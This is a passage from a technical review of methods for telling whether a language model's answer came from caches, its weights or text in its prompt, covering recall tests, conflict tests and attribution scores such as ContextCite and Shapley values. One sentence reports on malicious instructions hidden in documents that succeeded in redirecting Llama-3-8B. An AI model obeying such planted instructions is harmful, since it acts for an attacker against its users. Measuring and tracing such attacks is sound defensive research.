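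In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) ran a similar audit of OpenRouter in November and December 2025, using models from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. Accounts using OpenRouter's default setup shared caches because OpenRouter sent their requests under its own credentials. Sharing did not occur when accounts contacted the providers directly, and it stopped when OpenRouter users supplied their own provider keys. The evidence for sharing was strong for Groq, whose usage data showed hits in all the cross-account tests, and for Fireworks, where the timing difference had a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. For OpenAI, only 4.8% of cross-account requests showed a hit, far below the 50% Fahey required for a positive result.

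A new account therefore doesn't guarantee an empty cache. A slow reply can also still be a cache hit. When Fahey sent requests directly to Groq, hits took 0.77 seconds on average and misses took 0.46, even though the usage data confirmed that the cache was working.

### Current controls

Providers now document most of what a tester needs. Cloudflare's gateway has a response cache similar to OpenRouter's. The table shows the controls as of late 2026.

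| Service | What it keeps | Sign of a hit | Lifetime | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5.6 and later) | Prefixes | cached_tokens above zero | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours, as chosen | Select explicit mode and mark no breakpoints |
| Anthropic | Prefixes, on request | cache_read_input_tokens above zero | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour, as chosen | Leave out cache_control |
| Google Cloud (Gemini) | Prefixes | cachedContentTokenCount above zero | Up to 24 hours by default | Set disableCache for the project and create no explicit caches |
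| OpenRouter | Finished answers, if turned on | X-OpenRouter-Cache-Status: HIT | 5 minutes by default, up to 24 hours | Turn it off, or send X-OpenRouter-Cache-Clear: true |
| Cloudflare | Finished answers, if turned on | cf-aig-cache-status: HIT | Set by the operator | Change the setting for the gateway or the request |

OpenAI offers no way to clear its prefix cache by hand, and its older models lack the explicit mode. With those models, a tester can change the start of the prompt or wait for the entry to expire. Microsoft says that on Azure, in-memory entries usually expire after 5 to 10 minutes without use and always within an hour of the last use, but extended retention can keep entries for up to 24 hours.

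Short questions often need no precautions against prefix caching. OpenAI's newer models cache only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, and Anthropic's minimum ranges from 512 to 4,096 depending on the model.

Testers who run their own server should check that clearing the cache works. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that the cache-erase command in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, reported success but left the cached state in place. The researchers discovered this from the number of cached tokens on the next request, and instead used a setting that forces the program to recompute the prompt each time.

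### Tests on a running system

Provider settings don't cover a response cache that an application's developer has added. The most direct test for one is to change the source and ask again. The tester puts the locker code 7316 in the prompt and asks for it, then changes the code to 2954 and asks the same question in a new conversation. If the answer is still 7316, something has carried it over, possibly a response cache, a memory store or conversation state. The tester should therefore repeat the test with memory and conversation state turned off.

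Putting a new random string at the start of the prompt defeats both prefix caches and response caches that require an identical request. Every arm should get strings of the same length, since the string adds text to the prompt. If the string comes later, a prefix cache can still reuse the text before it. OpenAI's models from GPT-6.2 onward place top-level instructions after the input, so a string in those instructions leaves the prefix intact. In Anthropic's API, tool definitions and the system prompt come before the user's message, so a string in that message won't stop the cache from reusing them.

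A semantic cache reuses a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one. Adding a random string to the prompt may not defeat it, because the string may barely change the question's embedding, or the application may compare only the question. A better test is to ask a question, then a paraphrase of it, then a similar question with a different correct answer. If the last two get the first answer word for word, the application probably has a semantic cache. A new answer to one paraphrase doesn't rule out a cache, since that wording may have fallen below the similarity threshold. It also doesn't show that the answer came from a new source, because models can respond differently to different wordings.

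Another test is to send an identical request many times at a non-zero temperature and see whether the answers vary. The request should allow many answers, such as a four-sentence story, because a model may well answer a factual question with "1889" every time even without a cache. If no single reply has more than a 30% chance, the chance that ten independent replies are all the same is at most 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. Ten identical stories would be strong evidence that the story was cached. Varied stories rule out a cache that returns one stored text unchanged, but not one that rewrites the text, as TweakLLM does.

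At temperature zero, identical answers are no evidence of replay, since the uncached runs in *Same Request, Different Answer* matched exactly too.

Usage fields are easy to check, but they report billing, which can differ from what the server did. OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* explains that changing the key that separates one customer's cache accounting from another's can produce a reported miss when no physical miss occurred. A count of zero cached tokens also doesn't rule out a response cache inside the application, which may have returned a stored answer without contacting the provider.

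Operators can check more reliably by comparing the application's answers with the provider's log, where every newly generated answer should have a matching request with output tokens. If the application gave 200 answers and the log shows only 140 requests that generated one, the other 60 came from somewhere else. The tester should exclude those 60 and run their questions again with the response cache off, even if the answers were correct.

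## Testing recall from the weights

Once the tester has ruled out caches, the closed-book arm can show whether the weights are enough to give an answer. But the test can err, because a model may fail to produce a fact its weights hold, or may answer correctly without having learned the fact.

### The closed-book procedure

The tester asks each question in a new session, with only a short instruction to answer without explanation. The request may still contain text the tester didn't type, because a chat template, which turns a conversation into the text the model reads, can add the current date. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), the template for Meta's Llama models also adds a fixed line giving the model's knowledge cutoff as December 2023. When some dates appeared next to that line, the models refused to answer or questioned the date so often that accuracy fell by 10 points or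 more. The tester should read the text the template produces and use the same date in every arm.

The tester also needs several wordings of each question, several answers to each wording, and a scoring rule chosen before the first run. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, did this for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They wrote two direct and two reverse questions for each fact. A direct question might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and a reverse question which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They collected eight answers to each question, had another model grade them, and computed:

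score = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

By their rule, a model knows a fact if it scores above 0.5 on all four questions.

The formula leaves out refusals, so a model that declined seven times and answered correctly once would get a perfect score. Refusals were rare in their data, but with a more cautious model the tester should add them to the denominator, since the aim is to measure how often the weights would have supplied the answer. Requiring all four questions is also stricter than necessary for attribution. If a user asked where Oasis first played, it doesn't matter whether the model can answer the reverse question.

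The closed-book arm should use the same reasoning setting as the answer under investigation. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed their four-question test on roughly 26 to 34% of facts when they had to answer at once, but on 11 to 12% when they could reason first. A tester who turned reasoning off could wrongly conclude that the weights were not enough to produce the answer.

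Even a clear pass doesn't show that the model used its weights when the prompt also contained the answer.

### Facts the model holds but doesn't produce

Calderon and colleagues tested whether those failures meant the facts were missing by giving each model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears and having it continue. The strongest models could supply 95 to 98% of the facts this way. Most of the facts they had failed to recall from a question alone were therefore in the weights.

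Rewording the questions made no detectable difference, but reversing them lowered recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it held when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed. A model may also be able to recall a fact under only some of the names for a person or thing, so *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a test that asks for the same fact under several names.

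The Wikipedia result also makes ablations harder to interpret. The passage helped the model produce the answer without containing it. A retrieved page could do the same, so removing the page could make the answer disappear even though the fact came from the weights. Before concluding that a fact came from a page, the tester should check that the page states it.

Even a thousand failed attempts at a question don't prove that a model's weights lack the answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small open models. On 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but a probe of its internal states ranked that answer above every wrong one. Such repeated failure is still strong evidence that the model would not have produced the answer from its weights alone.

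A scoring rule can also reject a correct answer because of how the model writes it. A model asked who owns the Paris Metro station Villiers may answer "RATP Group" when the answer key has "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)". El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* by allowing the model to write only names in the form the key uses. They built YAGO-QA, a set of 19,137 questions drawn from YAGO, a curated database of facts.

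For a question about an owner, their software first collects everything that YAGO lists as an owner. It arranges the names in a trie, a tree in which each path spells out one name token by token. As the model writes, the software blocks any token that doesn't continue a path, and the model chooses among the rest according to its usual probabilities. At the end of a name, the model can stop or add a separator and start another name.

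The separator is needed because many questions have several answers. The researchers scored these questions with F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that the model gives. If the key lists four football teams for Lionel Messi and the model names four teams, three of them correct, both shares are 75%, and so is F1.

With this method, Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. The paper presents the gain as knowledge that ordinary scoring had missed, but some of it probably comes from the shortlist, which rules out wrong answers much as a multiple-choice test does. When the researchers replaced the shortlist with a trie of all 3.6 million eligible YAGO entities, the score was only 35.8%. About 10 of the 13.7 points therefore depended on narrowing the candidates to those that fit the question. In one example, the constraint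 changes the answer itself and not just its wording, as the model names Punjabi as the language of an Indian television series when it answers freely, but Hindi, the correct language, under the constraint.

The method also requires control over how the model picks tokens, which most commercial services don't offer. Putting the candidates in the prompt is possible with any service, but the test is then no longer closed-book, because the answer is in the context. It is usually enough to list the accepted names in advance or use a grader that recognizes them.

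### Right answers without the knowledge

Guessing is easiest to correct for in multiple-choice tests. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with chance c of being right, its accuracy will be k + (1 − k) × c. Solving for k gives:

k = (accuracy − c) ÷ (1 − c)

*CLADE* (2026) applies this correction to a small model that had to pick the disease a drug is linked to from five options. The model was right 25.1% of the time, and chance is 20%, so it recalled about (25.1 − 20) ÷ 80, or 6.4%, of the answers. The correction assumes that the model picks each option with equal probability when it can't recall the answer. If it can rule out two of the five as implausible, chance is 33%, and a score of 25.1% is no evidence of recall.

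Models can guess the answers to open questions too, and pass@k makes guessing more likely to succeed because it counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model that doesn't know an answer has a 10% chance of guessing it on each attempt. Its chance of guessing correctly at least once in four attempts is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. In ten attempts, it is about 65%. On 200 questions it knows nothing about, the model would be credited with solving about 69 at pass@4.

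If the tester has an estimate of the guessing rate, the same formula can correct a pass@k score. At a 10% guessing rate, guessing alone gives a pass@4 of 34.4%, so a measured pass@4 of 60% becomes (60 − 34.4) ÷ 65.6, or about 39%. Requiring at least three correct answers out of four is simpler, and guessing at that rate would meet this requirement less than once in 200 questions.

Both calculations assume that each guess is independent, but a model may make the same guess every time. If it always answers "the United States" when it doesn't know someone's citizenship, it will be right about every American in every sample. El Hamdani and colleagues measured a baseline for YAGO-QA by giving the most common answer to each type of question, which scored 5.1%. Testers should compare a closed-book score with this kind of baseline as well as with random choice.

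A model may also deduce the answer from the question instead of recalling it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025, and that the answer is already settled, can deduce that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed similar shortcuts.

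*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) shows how to separate some of these cases. The researchers told six models to answer questions about a document collection without seeing any documents, and to guess if unsure. They sorted the correct answers into yes/no answers, other two-way choices, and specific facts such as names and values. The models got more than half of the two-way questions right, so they knew some of those answers too. For attribution, questions about details with many plausible values are better than two-way questions.

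### Negative controls

A negative control is a question the weights can't answer. If the model gets it right, the answer came from something else, such as a guess, a clue or a leak.

Recent events are a natural choice, but a model's stated training cutoff is not a safe limit because providers define the term differently. The cutoff may cover only the main training run, and later training on user preferences can add newer information. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the full training data.

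*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured when models' knowledge drops off. It used 200 four-option questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about financial facts that became public that month. The researchers plotted each model's closed-book accuracy by month and identified the month when it reached its lower level. This was June 2026 for both GPT-6 Astra, whose cutoff OpenAI gives as April 30, and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official cutoff was four months earlier, in February. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was February 2025, the same as the official date. Its accuracy fell from 37.0% in January to 27.2% in February, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

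A drop like this could also occur if the later questions were harder. Li and colleagues checked for this by giving the same questions to four older models that could not have known the answers. Those models stayed near 25% throughout, and their scores fell less than those of the five newer models. Even so, a model may still know individual facts from after its measured date.

Asking the model for its cutoff is less reliable still. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, while Anthropic gave January 2025 and the benchmark detected changes in the model's knowledge as late as December 2024. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o that denied knowing about anything after October 2023. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15. They point out that this might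 have been a guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

One recommendation is to treat the release date as the strict limit on what a model's weights can contain, since most providers don't change the weights after release. The prompt can still contain later news. The system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A good control is therefore a fact that became public after release, that nobody could easily have predicted, and that doesn't appear in the logged request.

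Invented entities, such as the Orvane Reading Room, avoid the problem of dates. But a model may decline to answer about an unfamiliar library and still guess about a real one, so low accuracy on invented entities may understate how often it guesses correctly about real ones. It makes sense to use both kinds of control, with questions that require the same type of answer as the real ones.

### Comparing models with different weights

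Researchers who can train models can also change the weights by training a model on a fact, and ask the same question before and after. This is equivalent to planting a fact in a search index.

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events and write about them as news stories, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the events, and the researchers kept only those it could not answer without the documents. They then continued training several open models on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text. Accuracy on the questions rose in these models but not in a control model trained only on the web text.

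Accuracy also rose, by slightly less, on questions about invented events that the researchers had kept out of training, probably because the models had picked up what GPT-4o's fictional answers tend to look like. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a second set of invented facts that stay out of training. If accuracy rises by 20 points on the trained facts and 15 on the others, only the 5-point difference is evidence that the model learned the particular facts.

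Another option is to train two models from scratch on different versions of the same text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) does this by anonymizing the names in one version. On LAMA, a standard test of factual recall, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 40.3% after ordinary training and 3.8% after anonymized training. General language ability and lucky guesses can therefore explain at most a small part of the 40.3%.

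Counterfactual memorization applies the idea to single documents. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as:

memorization of a document = average accuracy on it of models trained with it − average accuracy on it of models trained without it

Accuracy here is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. Training a new pair of models for every document would take far too much compute, so the researchers trained 400 small models for each dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. About 100 of the models had then seen any given document and 300 had not, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document.

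One news report about a suspended student scored 0.28, which means that models trained on it predicted 28 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that weren't. Two almost identical notices about stock options scored only about 0.04, because models that weren't trained on one had usually been trained on others like it. For the same reason, no single document would score highly for the date the Eiffel Tower opened. The score measures how much one document adds, so it can be near zero even for a fact reliably stored in the weights.

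The compute needed for retraining is still a problem for large models. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing the model's performance on a training text with that on unseen, equally common texts instead of retraining. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) also aims for a measure that needs less compute. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) runs many experiments within a single training run, so that they share the compute.

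Deleting every exact copy of a text from the training data may not stop a model from reproducing it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. It could still complete up to 40% of them, largely because near-copies remained. When they deleted every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the model could still complete about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A fact is even harder to remove than a text because another document can state it in entirely different words.

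### Passages, facts and membership tests

These experiments measure whether a model remembers a passage, meaning it can continue the passage word for word, and whether it knows a fact, meaning it can use the fact to answer a question in new words. A model may have one ability without the other. For example, it may be able to give the date the Eiffel Tower opened but not recite any page about it.

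A model can also memorize text without getting much better at answering questions about it. In one experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on structured lists of the invented facts instead of the documents. The models soon memorized most of the lists, but improved less on the questions than with any other version of the material. Training on varied documents worked better. Passage completion and closed-book questions are therefore poor substitutes for each other, since the first tests whether a model memorized a particular page and the second tests whether it could have answered a user's question.

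Membership tests check only whether a given document was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues evaluated one of the strongest in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). The tester trains many reference models, some with the document and some without, and records how well each predicts the document. The tester then checks which group the model under investigation resembles more.

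Researchers trained over 4,000 reference models, with up to a billion parameters, to test whether a document was in a model's training data. They reported results as AUC, the chance that the test scores a random document from the training data higher than a random one from outside it. Guessing would give 0.5. Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It reached 0.744 when a model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

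Some earlier tests had reported scores of about 0.8, but they compared documents from before a model's training cutoff with documents from after it. Older and newer texts differ in topics and vocabulary, so a test can tell them apart without detecting whether they were in the training data. In properly controlled comparisons, these tests often did little better than chance.

Even a perfect membership test would not establish where an answer came from, because a model may not learn a fact from a page in its training data, or may learn it elsewhere if that page was absent. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a membership test detected a text and how easily they could extract it from the model. A membership test can help when only one document contains the fact, because a positive result then makes it more plausible that a correct closed-book answer came from training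 rather than a guess.

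## Testing the use of text in the prompt

A closed-book test shows whether a model can produce an answer from its weights alone. When the prompt also contains the answer, the tester has to change the prompt and see whether the reply changes.

### Three ways to change a passage

Suppose a user pastes in a travel guide with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened to the public in 1889" and asks when the tower opened. The model answers "1889". The tester can change that sentence in three ways, asking the question many times with each version:

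| Change | New text | If the answer is still 1889 | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentence | None | The sentence is not necessary, because the weights or other text can supply the date | The sentence is necessary, or removing it had a side effect |
| Make it conflict | "The Eiffel Tower opened to the public in 1912" | Another source wins when the two disagree, or the model overlooked the sentence | An answer of 1912 means that the sentence wins when the two disagree |
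| Replace it with irrelevant text of equal length | "The river ferry runs every half hour in summer" | The sentence is not necessary, and a shorter prompt can't be the reason for the result | The content of the sentence is necessary, unless the new text did the damage |

Irrelevant text in a prompt can lower a model's score for the correct answer. In one example from *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave a model the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and recorded the logit for "Berlin", the raw score a model gives a word before it converts scores into probabilities. Putting "Germany's capital city is Berlin" in front raised the logit by 4.8. A sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, almost as much as the false statement that the capital is Munich, which lowered it by 2.6. The measured effect of the true sentence is therefore 4.8 when compared with no sentence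 and 7.1 when compared with the sentence about computers. Both comparisons are worth running because neither baseline is neutral.

The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" raised the score for "Berlin" by 1.8, probably because it showed the model what kind of answer to give. Here too, removing a passage can weaken an answer it doesn't contain. These figures come from one prompt, and the models in the study had at most about 8 billion parameters, so the effects may be smaller in current commercial models.

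Removing text can also change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text stating that John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is removed, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

### Facts that appear more than once

Removing one sentence from the travel guide leaves the answer in the prompt if the guide gives the date again in a timeline. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens in MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long PDFs whose annotators marked where each answer appears. For 19.5% of the questions in their test sample, another part of the document stated a required fact as fully as the marked part did. One question asks for the highest recorded percentage of voters who thought a campaign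 was dirtier than earlier ones. The annotators marked a chart on page 7 that shows the answer, 92%, but the text on that page also gives it, and so do a chart and a sentence on page 34.

Yuan and colleagues then covered facts with gray boxes and asked the questions again, using six-page inputs that always included a copy of the fact. Across four models, 76 to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct when the boxes covered only the marked location, compared with 20 to 53% when they covered every copy. For 41 to 56% of correct answers, covering one passage would have suggested that the model didn't need the fact, even though covering all the copies made the answer wrong. Boxes of the same size over random lines changed at most about 10% of answers. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model.

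The tester should therefore find all the copies of the fact and remove them together. Searching for the answer as a string finds most of them, but it also finds unrelated uses of the same number. When Yuan and colleagues had a model check each candidate first, they covered about a third as much of the page and still produced 78% of the difference between covering a single location and covering every copy. Removing all the copies shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read.

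### What a conflict test measures

In a conflict test, the tester first asks the model a question closed-book, meaning without context. *That's Deprecated!*, a 2025 paper on code generation, treats the model's reply as its parametric answer. The tester then adds a passage that contradicts this answer and sorts the new answers into parametric, conflicting and other.

Suppose the date in the guide is changed from 1889 to 1912, and the model then answers "1912". This shows that the guide can determine the answer, but not that it did so when the date was 1889. The model might always copy the guide's date, or it might recall 1889 from its weights and switch only when the guide gives a different date. Both processes produce the same answers with either date, so the test can't distinguish them. An answer of "1889" after the change would also be inconclusive, since a model that rejects an implausible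 date may still copy a plausible one.

The closed-book step also prevents testers from mistaking a lack of knowledge for a strong preference for the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) found that small models almost never gave the memorized author of a book when the prompt named a false one. But several of those models could not name a single author when the prompt did not supply one.

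### Conflict tests from 2021 to 2026

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) introduced an automatic way to create conflicts by replacing the answer in a supporting passage with another name of the same type. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, "Germany" became "Taiwan". The models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026).

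Later results were very different. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) made the same kind of substitution in every retrieved passage. A model trained to read many passages at once gave the memorized answer less than 3.6% of the time on one set of questions and less than 8.5% on another. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and by Jeripity Venkata's account, models followed them about 96% of the time. He attributes the gap between 47% and 96% mainly to the quality of the passages. After a simple substitution, the rest of the passage still describes Germany, so the text is no longer coherent.

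Researchers also asked whether such conflicts resemble ordinary use. For *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 5,490 pairs of real claims and evidence, with most of the evidence found by web search. About half of the evidence took no clear position or was insufficient to judge the claim. Conflicts with the model's memory were less common in these pairs than in the two synthetic datasets they examined, and tests on the synthetic data overestimated how much models use their context.

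In the *CUB* benchmark (2025), models with a stronger memory of a fact did better when the passage was irrelevant but worse when they were supposed to follow a passage that conflicted with that memory. The *Task Matters* benchmark (2025) found that a conflicting passage lowered accuracy even on tasks that required only the model's own knowledge. Telling a model to ignore the passage is therefore a poor substitute for removing it.

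In 2026, Jeripity Venkata ran conflict tests on five models with 450 questions. When a single false sentence preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model first answered the question unaided and was told in the next message that a new source disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Venkata attributes the fall to the model drawing on its trained knowledge. But the model's first answer was now in the prompt, so the false sentence contradicted that text as well as the knowledge in the weights. Being told of the disagreement may also have made the model more cautious.

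The result also depends on how well known the subject is. In the two-turn version, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence 84.6% of the time for obscure subjects and 53.8% for popular ones. A tester who uses only obscure facts may overestimate how often the model would follow a false sentence about a well-known fact, such as the date of the Eiffel Tower.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models on prompts containing false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London. Changing only the wording of the question shifted the rate of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points. For Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course" was enough to cause a shift this large. They also inserted a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question. With 128 tokens of this passage, one Pythia model followed the false statement 93%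 of the time, up from 29%, while the rate fell by up to 28 points in some Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in some Ministral models.

The result of a conflict test applies to the wording and layout used in that test. To learn about a particular answer, the tester should keep the original prompt and change only the fact being tested.

### Scoring each segment

A prompt may contain dozens of passages, and testers often want to know how much each one contributed to the answer. In the simplest method, leave-one-out, they remove one passage at a time and record how much the probability of the original answer drops.

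Suppose a prompt has three segments about the invented Orvane Reading Room. Segment A is a leaflet that gives the locker code as 7316, segment B is a notice that gives the same code, and segment C states that visitors must type the code backwards. The tester asks what a visitor should type. The answer, 6137, requires C and either A or B. Repeated runs give these results:

| Segments in the prompt | Correct answers |
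|---|---|
| A, B and C | 92% |
| A and C | 90% |
| B and C | 90% |
| A and B | 0% |
| One segment or none | 0% |

The leave-one-out scores are:

- A: 92 − 90 = 2 points
- B: 92 − 90 = 2 points
- C: 92 − 0 = 92 points

Removing both copies of the locker code, A and B, lowers accuracy by 92 points, so the code is as necessary as the instruction. Each copy scores near zero because the other can replace it, not because the code hardly matters.

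ContextCite, the method Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, removes segments in random combinations instead. It treats each sentence as a segment and works as follows:

1. Choose at random which sentences to keep, giving each one an even chance.
2. Compute the probability p that the model assigns to its original answer with only those sentences in the prompt.
3. Convert p to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better than a probability does.
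4. Repeat, usually 32 times or more.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the result from which sentences were present. The fitting method, Lasso, sets the weights of most unimportant sentences to zero.
6. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 combinations for a prompt of 98 sentences, because an answer usually depends on just a few sentences. Leave-one-out would have needed 98. Their method requires access to the model's probabilities and can miss indirect use of the prompt. If a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the second statement may follow from the first, in which case the method won't attribute it to any sentence in the prompt.

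A segment's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average amount it improves the result when the segments are added one at a time, in every possible order. The example has six orders. Segment A adds 90 points when it comes after C but before B, which happens in one order. It adds 2 points when it comes last, which happens in two orders, and nothing in the other three. Its Shapley value is (90 + 2 + 2) ÷ 6, or about 15.7.

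The table compares the three sets of scores. For simplicity, the linear model is an ordinary fit to the percentages for all eight combinations, without the conversion in step 3 or Lasso:

| Segment | Leave-one-out | Linear model | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (code) | 2 | 23 | 15.7 |
| B (same code) | 2 | 23 | 15.7 |
| C (type it backwards) | 92 | 68 | 60.7 |

The linear model and the Shapley values both give the copies some credit, but neither gives the code as much as the instruction. Without B in the prompt, A and C would each have a Shapley value of 45. Adding B lowers the code's total to about 31, although the answer depends on the code just as much as before.

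The linear model also makes poor predictions here. With C alone, the true accuracy is zero, but the linear model predicts 45% because a sum of separate effects can't represent "C and either A or B". Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many passages repeat the same information. They suggest holding back a few random removals and checking how well the linear model predicts their results.

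Yuan and colleagues saw the splitting when they ran ContextCite on their documents. Marked passages scored about a third as high when the fact had a copy as when it had none. All the copies together received about the same score as a single passage would have.

Exact Shapley values soon become impractical to compute because each added segment doubles the number of combinations. Six segments have 64 combinations and 20 have more than a million, so researchers usually estimate the values from a sample of combinations. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared Shapley values with leave-one-out for choosing which segments to keep, and found leave-one-out reasonable when computation is limited but less accurate and less robust. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation leave-one-out needs, partly by substituting a smaller model, though smaller substitutes reproduce the original model's scores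 less closely.

Scores are easiest to interpret when the weights can't supply the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in documents, and ContextCite ranked those instructions as the main cause of the response in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B.

A low score is harder to interpret. In another of their examples, the same model correctly named the party of Sir Robert Askin, an Australian politician, from a Wikipedia article. No sentence scored above 0.04, while the top sentence for a question about a musician scored 1.82. The model may have already known Askin's party, or the article may have mentioned it so often that no single sentence mattered. Asking the question without the article would help distinguish these explanations. If the model fails, its weights alone were not enough, and repetition in the article becomes the more likely explanation. If it succeeds,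 its own knowledge could explain the low scores, but so could repetition in the article.

### Scores before and after a model learns the material

Trinh and colleagues tested how these scores change when a model learns the material in its prompt. They built WMDP-Cyber++, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. Each question comes with six text segments, three from a collection used to fine-tune the models and three from a collection withheld from them. To find the segments, they searched each collection using the question and its correct answer, had GPT-4o rate ten candidates for relevance, and kept the three rated highest. GPT-4o then joined the six segments into one document in shuffled order, keeping a marker on each.

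Three models, Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Accuracy without any context rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

Researchers tried four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the highest-scoring parts. It scores each part both by removing it from the full context and by presenting it alone. TokenShapley compares the model's internal states for the answer with those for the context and computes Shapley-style values from the similarities.

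The paper evaluates each method by the k segments it ranks highest, using the base model. Top-k utility is the sufficiency ratio described earlier, and removal impact is the necessity ratio. The paper combines the two:

combined score = √(top-k utility × removal impact)

The combined score is the geometric mean of utility and removal impact (the square root of their product), so it is low if either measure is low. With one segment on Qwen3-32B, TokenShapley had a utility of 0.62 but a removal impact of only 0.05, so its combined score was 0.17.

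The researchers also compared each method's ranking of the segments before and after fine-tuning. They used rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the ranking.

| Method | Combined score, k = 1 (Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B) | Agreement of rankings (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38, 0.33, 0.20 | 0.42, 0.39, 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.16, 0.30, 0.17 | 0.43, 0.42, 0.46 |
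| AttriBoT | 0.31, 0.41, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.34, 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.61, 0.62, 0.46 | 0.36, 0.34, 0.37 |

TracLLM usually chose the most useful segments, but its rankings were among the least stable. ContextCite generally did better than TracLLM on the measures from the ContextCite paper, which use the probability of the original response instead of accuracy. Trinh and colleagues note that such measures favour methods that work in a similar way.

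Finally, they used the scores to label each segment as in-weight (from the fine-tuning texts) or in-context (from the withheld texts). Guessing would get half the labels right, and the best result was 0.52. They conclude that existing methods give unfaithful scores when the weights also hold the information, and that the scores can't separate the two sources.

### How far the results support the claim

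The labelling test used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context and the base model did not, so the fine-tuned weights were enough to answer every question. Removing a withheld segment from the prompt should therefore often affect the answer as little as removing one that appeared in the fine-tuning texts, and a method that measured the effect of removal perfectly could still score near 0.5.

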